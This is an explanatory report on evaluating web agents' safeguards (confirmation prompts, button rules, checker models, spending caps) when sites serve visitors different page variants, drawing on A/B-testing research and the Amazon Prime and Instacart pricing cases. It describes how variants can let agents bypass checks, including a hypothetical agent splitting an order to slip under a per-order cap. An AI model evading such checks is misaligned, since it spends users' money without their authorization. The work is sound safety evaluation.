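# Testing AI Agent Safeguards on Websites That Show Different Visitors Different Pages

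## Agent safeguards and why one web address serves many pages

A web agent is an AI system that operates websites for a user by reading pages, clicking and typing. People use them to order food, book travel, manage email and fill in forms. An agent that can do these things can also spend money, delete files and send messages, so developers add safeguards. A safeguard is anything meant to stop an agent from taking a consequential action the user did not authorize, such as a request for confirmation or a spending cap.

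Developers test safeguards by letting an agent work on web pages and counting the unwanted actions that the safeguards fail to stop. The result depends on which pages the agent receives, and websites do not show every visitor the same ones. Two agents that open the same address at the same moment may find different buttons, prices and checkout steps. A safeguard can work on one of these pages and fail on another, so a test on a single page may not predict how well it works on the rest.

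### What an agent does in a session

An agent works in a loop. It observes the current page, chooses an action, carries it out, and observes the resulting page. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes an early commercial example, Operator, which looked at screenshots of a browser and used a cursor and keyboard much as a person does. Its advertised uses included ordering groceries.

Other agents read the page's underlying code. *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one built on the open-source tool TaxyAI for a field study with blind and low-vision users. The software first simplified the code, removing invisible elements and numbering each remaining button, link or field. A language model then matched the user's request to one of the numbered elements and clicked it or typed into it. When a user asked for the cheapest sweetened sparkling water on Target's website, the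 agent searched for it, sorted the results by price and chose the first, without mentioning the other flavors at the same price.

Suppose an agent does a household's weekly grocery shopping. The user gives it a list and two conditions. It must ask before it places the order, and it must not spend more than $120. The agent searches for milk, adds a carton to the cart, works through the rest of the list and chooses a delivery time. When it reaches a page with a total and a button, it should stop and ask the user.

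Most of the steps before that button do little harm if they go wrong. *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) sorts web actions into three levels of risk. Using a search bar is safe. Adding an item to a cart is low-risk, because the user can take it out again. Deleting an account, sending an email or posting a public review is high-risk, because the consequences can be significant or irreversible, including legal and financial ones. For safeguards, an action counts as irreversible if the user cannot undo it, or can undo it only with real difficulty or expense. A grocery order may or may not be irreversible. If the shop accepts cancellations until the evening, the user can cancel a mistaken order in a few minutes, but if it has already packed the food, the user has to pay for the order.

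Agents make such mistakes even without an attacker. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI ran Operator on 100 prompts that resembled expected everyday use and found 13 errors. The user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe: an email to the wrong recipient, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date, and a wrong item in a food delivery order. Models have improved a great deal since January 2025, but these are still good examples of the errors safeguards are meant to prevent.

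### Four kinds of safeguard

The most familiar safeguard is a confirmation request, in which the model pauses before a consequential click and asks the user to confirm. Operator did this before sending an email or completing a purchase, and OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from the model's mistakes by about 90%. This protection depends on the model to identify which clicks are consequential and on the user to read the request before agreeing. Users do not always do so. OpenAI reported on its alignment blog that a sizable minority of internal users of its coding agent, Codex, had approved in advance every command beginning with the word "python", and that tired or inexpert reviewers approve commands they do not understand.

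A rule reduces the need for judgment by triggering a pause or a check whenever a page has a fixed feature, such as certain button text or a certain address. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes an address rule in Google's browser. Before the agent opens a banking or medical site, the software compares the address with a list of sensitive sites and asks the user to confirm. The instructions for the shopping agent in *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) use button text instead. They require a check of the cart before any click on "Proceed to checkout", "Place order", "Pay" or an equivalent, and the agent must not proceed if the cart holds something the user did not request, such as a membership or a warranty. The model applies this rule, so it can use some judgment about which labels are equivalent. Ordinary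 code that searched for only those three phrases would be more predictable but would miss a button labeled "Buy now".

The third kind is a second model that checks each action the first one proposes. Chrome has one, which Google calls the User Alignment Critic. When the main model proposes to add a T-shirt to a cart, the critic decides whether this serves the user's stated goal and either approves it or sends the main model back to plan again. The critic sees only a short description of the action and never the raw page, so a malicious page cannot feed it instructions directly. WebGuard's version has a much wider view. Zheng and colleagues define it as a function

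f(S, A, R) → y

where S is the state of the page (its code, a screenshot, its address), A is the proposed action, R is the written definition of the risk levels, and y is the resulting label: safe, low or high. If the label reaches a threshold that the user has set, the agent pauses and the user approves, rejects or changes the action. The difference in what the two checkers see matters later, because a model that reads the page can be misled by the page, while a model that reads a summary depends on whoever wrote the summary.

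A cap is the simplest of the four. *Approval threshold* (Rijo, 2026) gives the example of an agent that buys advertising under a $20,000 limit and has to wait for a person to approve a $25,000 purchase. The grocery agent's $120 cap works the same way. A payment card that enforces the cap checks the actual charge, but if the software uses a total that the agent read off the checkout page, the cap is reliable only if that total is correct.

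Products usually combine several of these safeguards. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a line of always-on agents that combine custom rules set by the user with a separate check before the agent acts. The grocery agent could easily have all four safeguards.

### How evaluators measure a safeguard

To test a safeguard, an evaluator runs the agent through tasks that could lead to unauthorized actions and counts how many of those actions the safeguard fails to stop. The failure rate is that count divided by the number of tasks. Running the same tasks with the safeguard off shows how much of the safety comes from the safeguard and how much comes from the agent avoiding such actions on its own.

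OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of a confirmation policy, a text that tells the model when it must pause for the user's approval. OpenAI placed its models in realistic workplace applications (email, messaging, web browsing, sales software) and gave them tasks with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. Every task could be completed safely. The policy reduced the rate of unauthorized transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for the newer GPT-6 Astra, which made far fewer of them even without the policy. It did not reduce GPT-6 Astra's rate of leaking data (4.3% without the policy, 4.5% with it), which shows that a safeguard can work for one kind of harm and not for another. Because OpenAI chose the tasks to provoke errors, none of these figures estimates how often ordinary users lose money.

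Some evaluations use a narrower measure, the safeguard's recall, which is the fraction of moments needing an intervention in which it intervened. Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it, across 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. Zheng and colleagues consider even 95% recall intolerable where money or legal commitments are at stake, because one risky action in 20 would still pass. The leading models they tested in 2025 caught fewer than 60% of high-risk actions, and a small model they trained for the job caught 76%.

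### The page in the test and the page in use

These figures describe what happened on the pages served to the agents in the test. Treating a failure rate as a promise to users assumes that their agents will receive the same pages, or pages that are no harder. Evaluators rarely state this assumption, and it can be badly wrong.

Suppose the grocery site sends 90% of its visitors to a checkout with a review page, a full total and a "Place order" button. The other 10% get a new design, in which choosing a delivery time immediately submits the order and charges the saved card. The evaluator's browser gets the first design. The agent stops to ask before ordering in all 200 test runs, so the measured failure rate is zero. On the new design, the same agent treats choosing a delivery time as another harmless step and orders without asking in 60% of sessions. Across all users, the failure rate is 0.10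 × 0.60, or 6%. Another thousand runs from the evaluator's browser might never reveal the problem, because a site comparing two designs usually keeps a returning visitor on the same one.

The other safeguards could fail on the new design too. A rule that searches for "Place order" would not find that text. A checking model given only the description "choose delivery time, Tuesday at six" would probably approve the action, since the user did want a delivery. And if the new page shows $112 for the food and adds the delivery fee and tip afterwards, a spending cap that relies on the displayed figure would allow an order of more than $120. The numbers and the design are invented, but neither is unusual.

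Published evaluations seldom address the problem of one web address serving different pages to different visitors. WebGuard covers 193 websites and tests whether a checking model copes with rarely visited sites, unfamiliar sites and entire subject areas that were missing from its training, but none of those tests keeps the address fixed and changes the visitor. OpenAI breaks down its results for GPT-6 Astra by model and type of harm, without saying whether any page came in more than one version. The problem remains whether evaluators use live sites or replicas, which are copies of websites that they host themselves. On a live site, the evaluator gets whichever page the site serves, and on a replica, the agent gets whichever page somebody copied.

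A variant is one of the different pages or flows that a site serves at the same address during the same period. Five sources account for most of the differences an agent can meet. First, companies run experiments that show competing designs to different visitors, and they release new features to a small share of visitors before the rest. Second, they personalize pages using the visitor's account, including purchase history, saved cards and memberships; the grocery delivery company Instacart has shown shoppers different prices for the same item as an experiment. Third, they adapt pages to the language, currency and law of the visitor's country. Fourth, they may recognize an agent as automated and block it, challenge it or send it a different page. Fifth, page churn, the rotation of advertisements, recommendations and stock notices, makes two visits differ even when nothing about the visitor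 has changed. Unlike churn, the first four sources follow an assignment, a rule that selects the variant based on the visitor profile. This profile consists of the account, cookies, location, device, browser and declared identity that the site can detect.

Page churn is the easiest of the five to measure, since repeating the test is enough. *PersonaTrail* (2026), a benchmark of personalized agents on live websites, repeated its test three times for two models, both set to give the most predictable output so that the remaining variation came mainly from the web itself. The scores had a standard deviation of at most 1.4 percentage points. That is reassuring for ranking agents by average success, but it is much weaker evidence about safeguards. An average over many tasks can hold steady while individual pages change a good deal, and repeating a run from one setup reveals little about what a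 visitor with another account or in another country would receive.

A test run from one location can be repeatable without representing what users elsewhere see. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence WebVoyager*, audited a widely used benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 live websites. They note that the sports site ESPN may use entirely different layouts depending on location, and that sites in the European Union may have to display a cookie consent banner that an agent must deal with first. Many studies that used the benchmark do not disclose where their agents ran. As one remedy, the audit proposes running every agent from a single country, such as the United States. This is sensible for comparing two agents, since both then face the same pages, but a safeguard meant to protect users in forty countries would be tested in only one of them.

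The same audit documents a separate problem: websites change over time. More than 75 of the benchmark's tasks contained fixed dates, such as a search for a hotel in Bali in January 2024, and no agent could complete them as written once the dates had passed. Sites also drop features and redesign their pages. Evaluators can handle these changes by updating the tasks and testing again. But retesting may not reveal differences between visitors at one moment, because a test next month from the same browser, account and country may well return the same variant, while other users' agents continue to encounter variants that nobody tested. The two problems overlap when a company introduces a new checkout gradually. Visitors see different pages during the rollout, and once everyone has the new page, the old test result is out of date.

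## How experiments, feature flags and staged rollouts assign a variant to each visitor

Companies compare designs in online experiments, or A/B tests, because they are bad at guessing which changes will work. *Introduction and Motivation* (Kohavi, Tang and Xu, 2020), the opening chapter of a textbook on online experiments, gives an example from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. An employee suggested longer headlines for advertisements, but more than six months passed before a developer tested the idea on a random selection of users. The change raised revenue by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone.

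To compare designs fairly, a site has to assign each visitor a design at random, and it usually has to keep showing that visitor the same one. The site's software does both with a short calculation that it can repeat on every visit.

### From an identifier to a variant

The calculation starts with an identifier. For a customer who has logged in, this is usually the account number. For anyone else it is usually a random number that the site saved in the browser as a cookie on the first visit. The software joins the identifier to the name of the experiment and passes the combined text through a hash function, a formula that turns any text into a large number. The number looks random, but the same text always produces the same number. The software then reduces the number to one of a fixed set of buckets and looks up that bucket in a table of variants. With 1,000 buckets, the formula is

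bucket = hash(experiment name + identifier) mod 1,000

where "mod 1,000" means the remainder after division by 1,000, or simply the last three digits.

The grocery site from the earlier example gives 10% of its visitors a new checkout. Its table lists the new design for buckets 0 to 99 and the old one for buckets 100 to 999. When a visitor arrives with the cookie number 48213, the software hashes the text "new-checkout:48213". If the result is 2,846,193,507, the visitor falls in bucket 507 and gets the old checkout. On the next visit, the software repeats the calculation and gets the same bucket, so it serves the same design. The site does not have to keep a list of who belongs in which group.

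The formula includes the experiment's name so that each experiment sorts visitors into buckets differently. If the software hashed the cookie number alone, the same tenth of visitors would land in buckets 0 to 99 every time and would receive every new design at once. With the name included, the text "new-search:48213" might give 1,190,427,062, which puts the same visitor in bucket 62, so this person gets the new search page along with the old checkout.

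### One account is one draw

A thousand runs on one account all fall in the same bucket, so they amount to a single draw.

Clearing the cookies forces a new draw, because the site no longer recognizes the browser and gives it a new number, say 90377. If "new-checkout:90377" hashes to 3,305,118,034, the visitor is now in bucket 34 and gets the new checkout. Clearing cookies does not force a new draw in an experiment that uses the account number, because that number is the same after the next login. Kohavi, Tang and Xu recommend assigning variants by user, but they note that some experiments draw again for each page, each session or each 24-hour period. In those experiments, repeated runs sample more than one variant.

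Persistence also affects which users are harmed. In the grocery example, the agent ordered without asking in 60% of sessions on the new checkout. Suppose the experiment lasts four weeks and every user orders once a week. With persistent assignment, a tenth of the users get the new checkout all four times, and about 97% of them get at least one unauthorized order (1 − 0.4⁴, if the sessions are independent). The other nine tenths get none. If the site instead assigned a checkout at random for each session, about 22% of all users would get at least one. The failure rate per session is 6% either way, but persistent assignment concentrates the failures in one group of users. An evaluator or developer whose account is assigned to the old checkout would have trouble reproducing the complaints.

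Four weeks is a realistic length for a website experiment. *A meta-analytic investigation of p-hacking in e-commerce experimentation* (2020) covers 2,482 experiments that 245 online retailers ran between 2014 and 2017 on one commercial testing platform. The median experiment lasted 28 days and included about 38,000 visits. The longest lasted more than a year.

### Many experiments at once

A site could keep experiments from interfering with each other by placing each visitor in only one, but it would soon run out of visitors, since ten experiments that each need a tenth of the traffic use all of it. Placing every visitor in every experiment avoids this shortage, but the experiments can then conflict. For example, one might move the order button to a page that another removes.

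Google sorted experiments into layers, a method for which the usual reference is *Overlapping Experiment Infrastructure* (Tang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2010). Under the central rule, which Agarwal, Arbanovella and colleagues give in a patent that Google applied for in 2009, a single search query can take part in several experiments, but at most one in each layer. In a later summary, O'Brien and Tang (2011) describe the assignment as orthogonal, which means that knowing a visitor's group in one layer doesn't help predict their group in another. Shares therefore multiply, so if half of the grocery site's visitors get the new search page and a tenth get the new checkout, 5% get both.

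The method is now a standard feature of commercial testing software. *Layers*, a documentation page from the vendor Statsig, recommends putting experiments in the same layer when they touch the same part of a product and could interfere with each other. The site's operator has to judge what counts as interference, probably with human visitors in mind. For example, one experiment might relabel "Place order" as "Continue" for 10% of visitors, while another, in a separate layer, hides the order total in a click-to-open panel for 20%. A person can cope with both changes, but the first could defeat an agent's button rule and the second its spending cap. Both changes would appear together for 2% of visitors, and testing each one separately would not reveal what happens when both safeguards fail.

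The number of experiments an agent meets depends mostly on the size of the site. Larsen, Stallrich and colleagues (2022) report in *Statistical Challenges in Online Controlled Experiments* that a user of a large technology company's product may be in hundreds of experiments at a time, and that the combinations can produce billions of versions of one product. Bing runs more than 10,000 experiments a year. Kohavi, Tang and Xu list Amazon, Airbnb, Booking.com, eBay and Uber, where people might well send an agent, among the companies that run thousands to tens of thousands of experiments a year.

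Ordinary shops run far fewer experiments. The median retailer in the sample of 2,482 experiments ran only four. Optimizely, which sells testing software, examined the experiments that more than 900 companies created in 2022 and found that about 200 a year was enough to put a company in the top 10%. If those experiments lasted 45 days on average, as tests in the retail sample did, such a company would have about 24 running at any moment, while a small grocer may well have none.

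Sites discard most of the designs they test. Optimizely reports that about one in eight experiments improve their main measure, and Kohavi, Tang and Xu give 10–20% for some measures at Bing and Google. An agent can therefore cause harm on a page that the site withdraws a few weeks later, before anyone has thought to test the agent on it.

### Feature flags, targeting rules and staged rollouts

A feature flag is a switch in a site's code that turns a feature on or off for chosen visitors without a new release. For example, the code may contain both an old checkout and a new one, and the software checks the flag each time a visitor arrives to decide which to run. Experiments often use the same software, though their purpose is to measure a difference rather than control a release. The important difference for an evaluator is that flags can change faster. An engineer who sees a rise in failed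 payments can turn off a flag in minutes, so a variant may disappear between two test runs on the same afternoon.

Targeting rules usually come first and determine who is eligible. The flag for the new checkout might be on for all employees, off for everyone outside the United States, and on for 10% of the remaining visitors who have a saved card. Only the remaining visitors with a saved card go through the hash, which selects the 10%. A visitor who fails a targeting rule gets the default page regardless of bucket.

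When a site targets variants at particular groups of visitors, an evaluator can't reach all of them by clearing cookies. A browser without cookies gets a new random assignment, but the site also treats it as a new visitor with no saved card or order history. Clearing cookies again won't reveal a checkout that the site reserves for returning customers. Sampling that checkout takes many separate accounts, each with a saved card.

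A staged rollout uses the same table of buckets to release a feature to a growing share of visitors. The grocery site first releases its new checkout to 1% of visitors, those in buckets 0 to 9. If nothing breaks, the site extends it to buckets 0 to 99, then 0 to 499, and finally to everyone. The visitor in bucket 34 gets the new design at the second step and keeps it from then on, while the visitor in bucket 507 gets it only at the last step. Gradual release was among the original aims of Google's system, and *The experiment infrastructure at Google* (2011) quotes the engineers' wish for "gradually ramping up a change to all traffic".

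Some rollouts select machines instead of people. Google Cloud describes releasing low-level changes to its computers first on 1% of the company's machines and then in waves, with every program on a chosen machine receiving the change. Such changes rarely affect what visitors see. But if a site released a new page this way, a visitor could get the old page from one machine and the new page from another a minute later, which would look like page churn.

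In a rollout, an operator decides when to change the shares, whereas bandit software changes them continuously, sending more visitors to whichever design is doing better. The name comes from gamblers choosing among slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", with unknown payouts. Suppose the grocery site starts with an even split. After 1,000 visits to each design, the old checkout has produced 40 orders and the new one 60, so the software moves to a split of 20% and 80%. This raises the new design's exposure share, the fraction of an agent's real sessions in which that design appears, from 50% to 80%. With the 60% failure rate from before, the agent's overall failure rate rises from 30% to 48%, although neither the agent nor either page has changed.

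The software could send more visitors to the more dangerous page. A design on which agents order without asking produces more completed orders, which is what shops want. The conversion rate, the share of visitors who make a purchase, was a target in 89% of the 2,482 retail experiments and the only target in 82%. If agents made up enough of the traffic, and the site did not exclude them from its counts as automated, their mistakes would count as a success for the new design. An ordinary experiment has the same weakness, but its traffic shifts only once, when the site adopts the winner.

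### What an outsider can count

Some experiments run in the visitor's browser. The site adds a vendor's script to its pages, and after the page arrives, the script chooses a variant and rewrites the text, buttons or layout. The script needs the details of the experiments to do this, so anyone who opens the page's code may be able to read them.

Reisman's *A Peek at A/B Testing in the Wild* used this openness to count sites' experiments. In January 2016, a Princeton University crawler visited the 100,000 most popular websites and saved the scripts it found. Optimizely's script was on 3,306 of the sites, and each copy listed the site's experiments with their variations and audiences. Sites could define an audience by location, cookies or browser type. Reisman counted about 51,000 experiments, with an average of 15.2 per site and 2.4 variations per experiment.

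Many of the experiments were harmless, such as those testing alternative headlines on news sites, but some concerned money. Two charities ran experiments that changed the default donation amount, so an agent that accepted the default would have given a different sum depending on the variant it was assigned. A maker of fitness trackers singled out six internet addresses under the label "IP addresses Spending more than $1000" and showed those visitors a button that said either "learn more" or "buy now". A rule that pauses the agent at the words "buy now" would have been triggered for only some of those visitors.

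If a site has 15 experiments with an average of 2.4 variations each, and a visitor can be in all of them, there are about 500,000 possible combinations (2.4¹⁵), which is too many to test. Any single page has far fewer versions, because most experiments apply only to particular addresses, experiments in the same layer do not combine, and targeting rules exclude some visitors. A headline test on the home page, for example, does not affect the checkout. Many entries on Reisman's lists were also not live comparisons. Developers had used the tool for quick repairs, including one to a broken sign-in link on an empty cart, and had left behind experiments with names like "delete me". If three of the 15 experiments affect the checkout, an evaluator can test all of the roughly 14 combinations (2.4³) they produce.

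The 500,000 figure is an upper bound only for the experiments in that one script. A site may use several tools, and some sites write their own. The *New York Times*, for example, used Optimizely but tested headlines with its own code. The census is also more than ten years old.

Other experiments run on the server, where the site chooses the variant before it sends the page. The page contains no list of the other variants and usually no sign of an experiment. An evaluator can discover such an experiment only by comparing pages across many identifiers, and then has to tell the differences it causes from ordinary changes to the page.

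The experiments that matter most for safeguards are probably the hardest to see. A script in the browser can reword a button or hide a fee, but changing the step at which a site charges the card generally requires a change on the server. An evaluator who finds no checkout experiments in the browser script has therefore ruled out only some of the possible ones. Evaluators can also miss experiments that do run in the browser. Many automated browsers block third-party scripts to save time, and a browser that blocks the script that runs an experiment will always show the original page.

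### Documented experiments on enrollment and cancellation

Companies seldom publish experiments on the steps where a customer commits to something. Larsen and colleagues mention an experiment that led Amazon to move its credit card offers from the home page to the checkout, a change that earned the company tens of millions of dollars a year. Far more detail came out when the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued Amazon over Prime, its subscription for faster delivery and other services.

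The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) alleges that Amazon regularly tested new designs for the parts of its checkout that enroll customers in Prime. One part was a page that non-members could not skip before the final checkout step. It had a large orange button to enroll and a small blue link to decline. In 2018, an Amazon team tried a clearer version on a small segment of US customers. It changed the button from "Get FREE two-day shipping" to "Start your 30-day FREE trial", changed the link from "Continue without fast, free shipping" to "No Thanks", and moved the price and the automatic renewal out of the small print. Sign-ups fell, and the Prime division ended the project.

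While that test ran, two agents could reach the same checkout step and find different words on a button with the same effect. A checking model that saw only the description "click 'Get FREE two-day shipping'" would have had good reason to approve the click, since the user presumably wanted cheap delivery. The label "Start your 30-day FREE trial" would at least have indicated a subscription.

The FTC also described several versions of the checkout, chosen by factors such as whether the customer had already declined Prime. By late 2022, a customer who created an account while making a first purchase saw two buttons, "Sign up for Prime" and "Not right now". A customer with an existing account saw an orange button labeled "Get FREE Prime Delivery with Prime" and a link to decline. Evaluators often create new accounts for their tests, so they would have seen the plainer wording.

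The order of events would have defeated other safeguards too. According to the FTC, clicking the orange button started the Prime trial even if the customer then abandoned the purchase, so a rule that checks the cart just before "Place your order" would have acted too late. A spending cap would not have blocked the enrollment, because the trial was free for 30 days and only then cost $14.99 a month (in 2023). Canceling took at least six clicks from Amazon's home page on a computer and at least eight on a phone.

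Cancellation could also differ between customers. In a 2021 memo, Prime staff raised the option of simplifying cancellation for some members while giving others a longer process designed to persuade them to stay. Executives made no change then. The FTC alleged that Amazon substantially revised the process for "at least some subscribers" shortly before the agency sued in 2023. An agent that learned the short process on one account might stop too early on another, where clicking "Continue to Cancel" only opened the next page.

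Most of these details are allegations that no court has tested at trial. But in September 2025 a judge ruled on one central point, finding that Amazon had taken customers' billing information before disclosing all the material terms of Prime, according to the order in *Amazon FTC Settlement Information*. Amazon settled that month for a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). The settlement also requires Amazon to keep detailed records of every version of its enrollment and cancellation screens, including hidden links and text that appears only when the cursor passes over it, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Beyond the Click-to-Cancel Rule*. An evaluator of agent safeguards would need a similar archive and the share of customers who received each version.

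## Accounts, personalization and individual prices

A customer's account can change what a click does, even at a shop that runs no experiments. Once the customer logs in, the site can use a saved delivery address, a saved card and agreements from earlier visits to skip the pages that would otherwise request them, and many safeguards act on those pages.

### What changes when a visitor logs in

Saved cards and addresses matter most for irreversible actions. An agent on a new account at the grocery site can't buy anything by accident, because the site has no card to charge. The agent first has to enter an address and a card number, and the payment form is a clear sign that a purchase is near. Returning customers don't see that form, so an agent using their accounts doesn't get that warning.

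One-click ordering lets customers with a saved card and address order straight from a product page. Amazon patented the method in 1999. The patent expired in 2017, and other shops can now use it.

Memberships change which offers appear. Amazon showed its Prime enrollment page only to non-members. The FTC brought a similar case against Instacart, alleging that it offered a free trial without disclosing that accepting would automatically enroll customers in its Instacart+ subscription. Instacart agreed in December 2025 to refund $60 million, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*, though it denied wrongdoing. An agent on a member's account would have no reason to start such a trial, while an agent on a new account might accept one to get free delivery. Because new accounts are riskier for enrollments and old accounts for purchases,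 an evaluator can't treat either as the worst case.

Customers also give permissions that remain in effect after a visit. For example, a customer may have agreed months ago to let a grocery site replace sold-out items with similar ones. An agent with a $120 spending cap orders $118 of food, but two hours later the shop replaces the butter with a more expensive brand and charges $121. On a new account, the site would have shown the replacement option during checkout, where the agent could have declined it.

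Recommendations and items left in the cart affect what the agent buys. A returning customer may see a "buy it again" list above the search results, and the cart may still hold a bottle of wine that someone else in the household added. The agent could be wrong to buy the wine or to delete it. The agent in the shopping benchmark described earlier had instructions not to proceed if the cart held anything the user had not requested. A new account starts with an empty cart, so a test that uses one would not show how the agent applies this rule to leftover items.

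### One click with two effects

Suppose the grocery site also sells coffee machines, with a "Buy now" button beside each one. A new visitor who clicks the button hasn't bought anything yet, because the site still asks for an address, then a card, and then shows a review page with the total and a "Place order" button. When a returning customer with one-click ordering clicks the same button, the site completes the purchase by charging the saved card and shows a page that says "Thank you for your order".

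A checking model can have trouble telling these two clicks apart. WebGuard's checker, for example, labels a click based on the page, the proposed action and the definitions of the risk levels. If the product page looks the same to both visitors, these inputs are identical, and the checker has no basis for labeling the clicks differently. It can label both high-risk, which protects the returning customer but interrupts the new visitor unnecessarily, or label both low-risk and miss a real purchase. Real pages often contain a clue, such as the customer's name in a corner, but a name doesn't show whether one-click ordering is on. Developers could solve the problem by giving the checker the account's payment settings, or by having the user turn off one-click ordering before the agent starts.

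Evaluators can keep mistakes from costing money by testing on new accounts without a working card, but these accounts lack the settings that let a single click spend money. Accounts with a history take work to create, as Hannak, Soeller and colleagues found in *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites* (2014). To give test accounts a purchase history on travel sites, they made reservations by hand every night for a week, chose hotel rooms that guests pay for on arrival, and canceled everything afterwards. They did not do this for general retailers, because they would have had to buy goods and return them.

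### The Instacart price study

Prices can also differ between accounts. In September 2025 Groundwork Collaborative, an American economic think tank, worked with Consumer Reports and the nonprofit news organization More Perfect Union to test this on Instacart. Volunteers joined a video call, opened Instacart at the same time, selected the same store and added the same 18 to 20 items to their carts. They took screenshots of the prices and stopped before paying.

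The researchers ran four tests online, covering a Safeway in Seattle, a Safeway in Washington, D.C., and Target stores in Saint Paul, Minnesota, and North Canton, Ohio. They ran a fifth in person at another Safeway in Washington, D.C. Of the 437 participants, 193 gave usable data. Most of the others had sent incomplete screenshots or chosen the wrong store, size or quantity.

Instacart offered 74% of the items at more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. A dozen eggs at one Washington store had five prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. Some of these differences canceled out over a whole basket, and totals varied by about 7% on average.

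Shoppers fell into groups, and everyone in a group saw the same price for each item. In Saint Paul, seven groups covered nearly all shoppers. About a quarter saw the lowest total, $81.24, and 5% saw the highest, $86.78. In one test, a shopper with the lowest total still saw the highest prices for peanut butter and carrots.

The in-person test checked whether the price differences arose because Instacart set prices by the shopper's location. Fourteen of the usable results came from people who sat in one conference room about a mile from the store and shopped on their own devices. Their prices varied just as those in the online tests did, so the shoppers' physical locations could not have caused the differences. The test doesn't rule out every use of location, because participants with older accounts may have had different home addresses on file.

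The researchers checked whether personal characteristics could explain the groups. They compared average prices by age, race, gender, income and frequency of Instacart use, and used regressions to estimate the effect of each characteristic with the others held constant. The differences were small and not statistically meaningful. If Instacart had charged richer people or frequent customers more, the comparison should have detected it, at least if the effect was large. Random assignment better explains why shoppers fell into a few groups whose members saw identical prices but had nothing visible in common.

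There is less evidence on shopping history than on demographics. The researchers did not collect shopping history in the Safeway tests, so the evidence comes only from the two Target stores. A sample of 193 could also miss a small effect, and nobody tested whether prices depended on other factors, such as the type of phone.

Instacart gave the same explanation, telling the researchers that it assigned customers to price groups at random, by product category and location, and used no personal or demographic data. Assignment by category would also explain why the shopper with the cheap basket saw a high price for peanut butter. The company called the tests limited and short-term, and said that only 10 retailers ran them and most customers saw the standard price. The study's results may be consistent with that last claim. In Seattle, 92% of shoppers saw a basket total above the lowest one, but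 for one box of crackers the most common price, which 62% of shoppers saw, was also the highest. Most people could have been paying a standard price while a few got a lower one.

Target replied that it had no business relationship with Instacart and did not dictate the prices there. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices and added a markup, and that it had been testing how large the markup should be. Target might therefore have been unable to tell an evaluator which prices shoppers were seeing under its name on Instacart.

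On December 22, 2025, two weeks after the study came out, Instacart ended all price tests on individual items. It promised that families shopping for the same items at the same time from the same store would see the same prices. The Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) reports that the company had sold the testing service to retailers since 2023 and would not say how many customers the tests had affected. An evaluator should no longer find these price groups on Instacart, but the study remains the best public record of what simultaneous visitors saw on a site where agents shop.

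### What the price groups do to a spending cap

The study reports totals of $114.34, $119.85 and $123.93 for the same basket at the Seattle Safeway. If the grocery agent ordered this basket on three accounts, one in each price group, and its $120 cap applied to the price of the food, the cap would block only the $123.93 order.

An evaluator using the first account might run the test 100 times and see no order over $120. A working cap, a cap with a bug that stops it from blocking anything, and no cap at all would all produce this result. Repeating the test with the cap turned off would expose the problem, because the failure rate would again be zero. On the third account, a broken cap would let every order through at $3.93 over the limit.

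The evaluator also wouldn't learn what the agent does after the cap blocks an order. The agent might ask the user, remove the peanut butter, or split the list into two orders of about $62, each of which would pass a per-order cap.

The evaluator can fix most of this by lowering the cap to $110, so that even the cheapest basket exceeds it. This works because the accounts differ only in a number that the evaluator can offset. It would not test how the agent handles a button with a different label or a checkout with a missing step. To test those, the evaluator has to encounter or copy them.

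The second account's total is only 15 cents under the cap, so even a small fee would push it over. The study did not record taxes or service fees, and the Associated Press reports that Instacart's service fees can add as much as 15% to an order. A fee of 5% would bring even the cheapest basket to $120.06. With that fee, a cap on the final charge would block all three orders, while a cap on the price of the food would let two through, and both customers would pay more than $120. A developer who tested only the first account, without a fee, could conclude that the two designs are equally safe.

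Discounts can mislead an agent even when the price is the same for everyone. At the Seattle store, every shopper could buy a box of saltine crackers for $3.99, but Instacart showed the original price as $5.93, $5.99 or $6.69, which made the discount 33%, 33% or 40%. If a user tells an agent to stock up whenever crackers are at least 40% off, it will do so only on an account that shows the $6.69 price.

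### Random experiments or personal targeting

Which accounts an evaluator needs to test depends on whether a site sets prices at random or by customer traits such as income, although a spending cap works the same way in both cases. If the site assigns prices at random, an evaluator who keeps creating accounts will eventually see every price group. The cheapest Seattle basket went to 8% of shoppers, so an evaluator would need 36 independently assigned accounts for a 95% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.92³⁶). If a site instead reserves a price for frequent customers with expensive phones, a thousand new accounts might never receive it.

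Most audits have found more experiments than personal targeting. Hannak and colleagues examined ten large retailers and six travel sites in the spring of 2014. They recruited 300 people, and whenever a participant's browser ran a search, the researchers' server ran the same search in two browsers without cookies. Differences between the results in those two browsers measured the site's ordinary noise. If the participant's results differed by more than that, the site was responding to something about the participant.

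They found such differences on nine of the 16 sites. On most sites fewer than 0.5% of products had inconsistent prices, but some gaps were large, such as a hotel priced at $633 for the participant and $565 in the other two browsers. Hannak and colleagues used "personalization" for any difference that depends on what the visitor's browser sends, including the type of device and whether the visitor is logged in, so the count of nine covers more than targeting by personal data.

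To find the causes, they created accounts that differed in one respect at a time. Most of these experiments showed no effect. Logging in changed some prices on two related travel sites, Cheaptickets and Orbitz, where members saw different prices for about 5% of hotels, on average $12 lower. The sites labeled these as "Members Only" prices. Travelocity lowered about 5% of its hotel prices by roughly $15 for visitors using Safari on an iPhone or iPad, but did not label the discounts. Priceline reordered its hotels after an account had clicked on or reserved cheap rooms, but did not change the prices.

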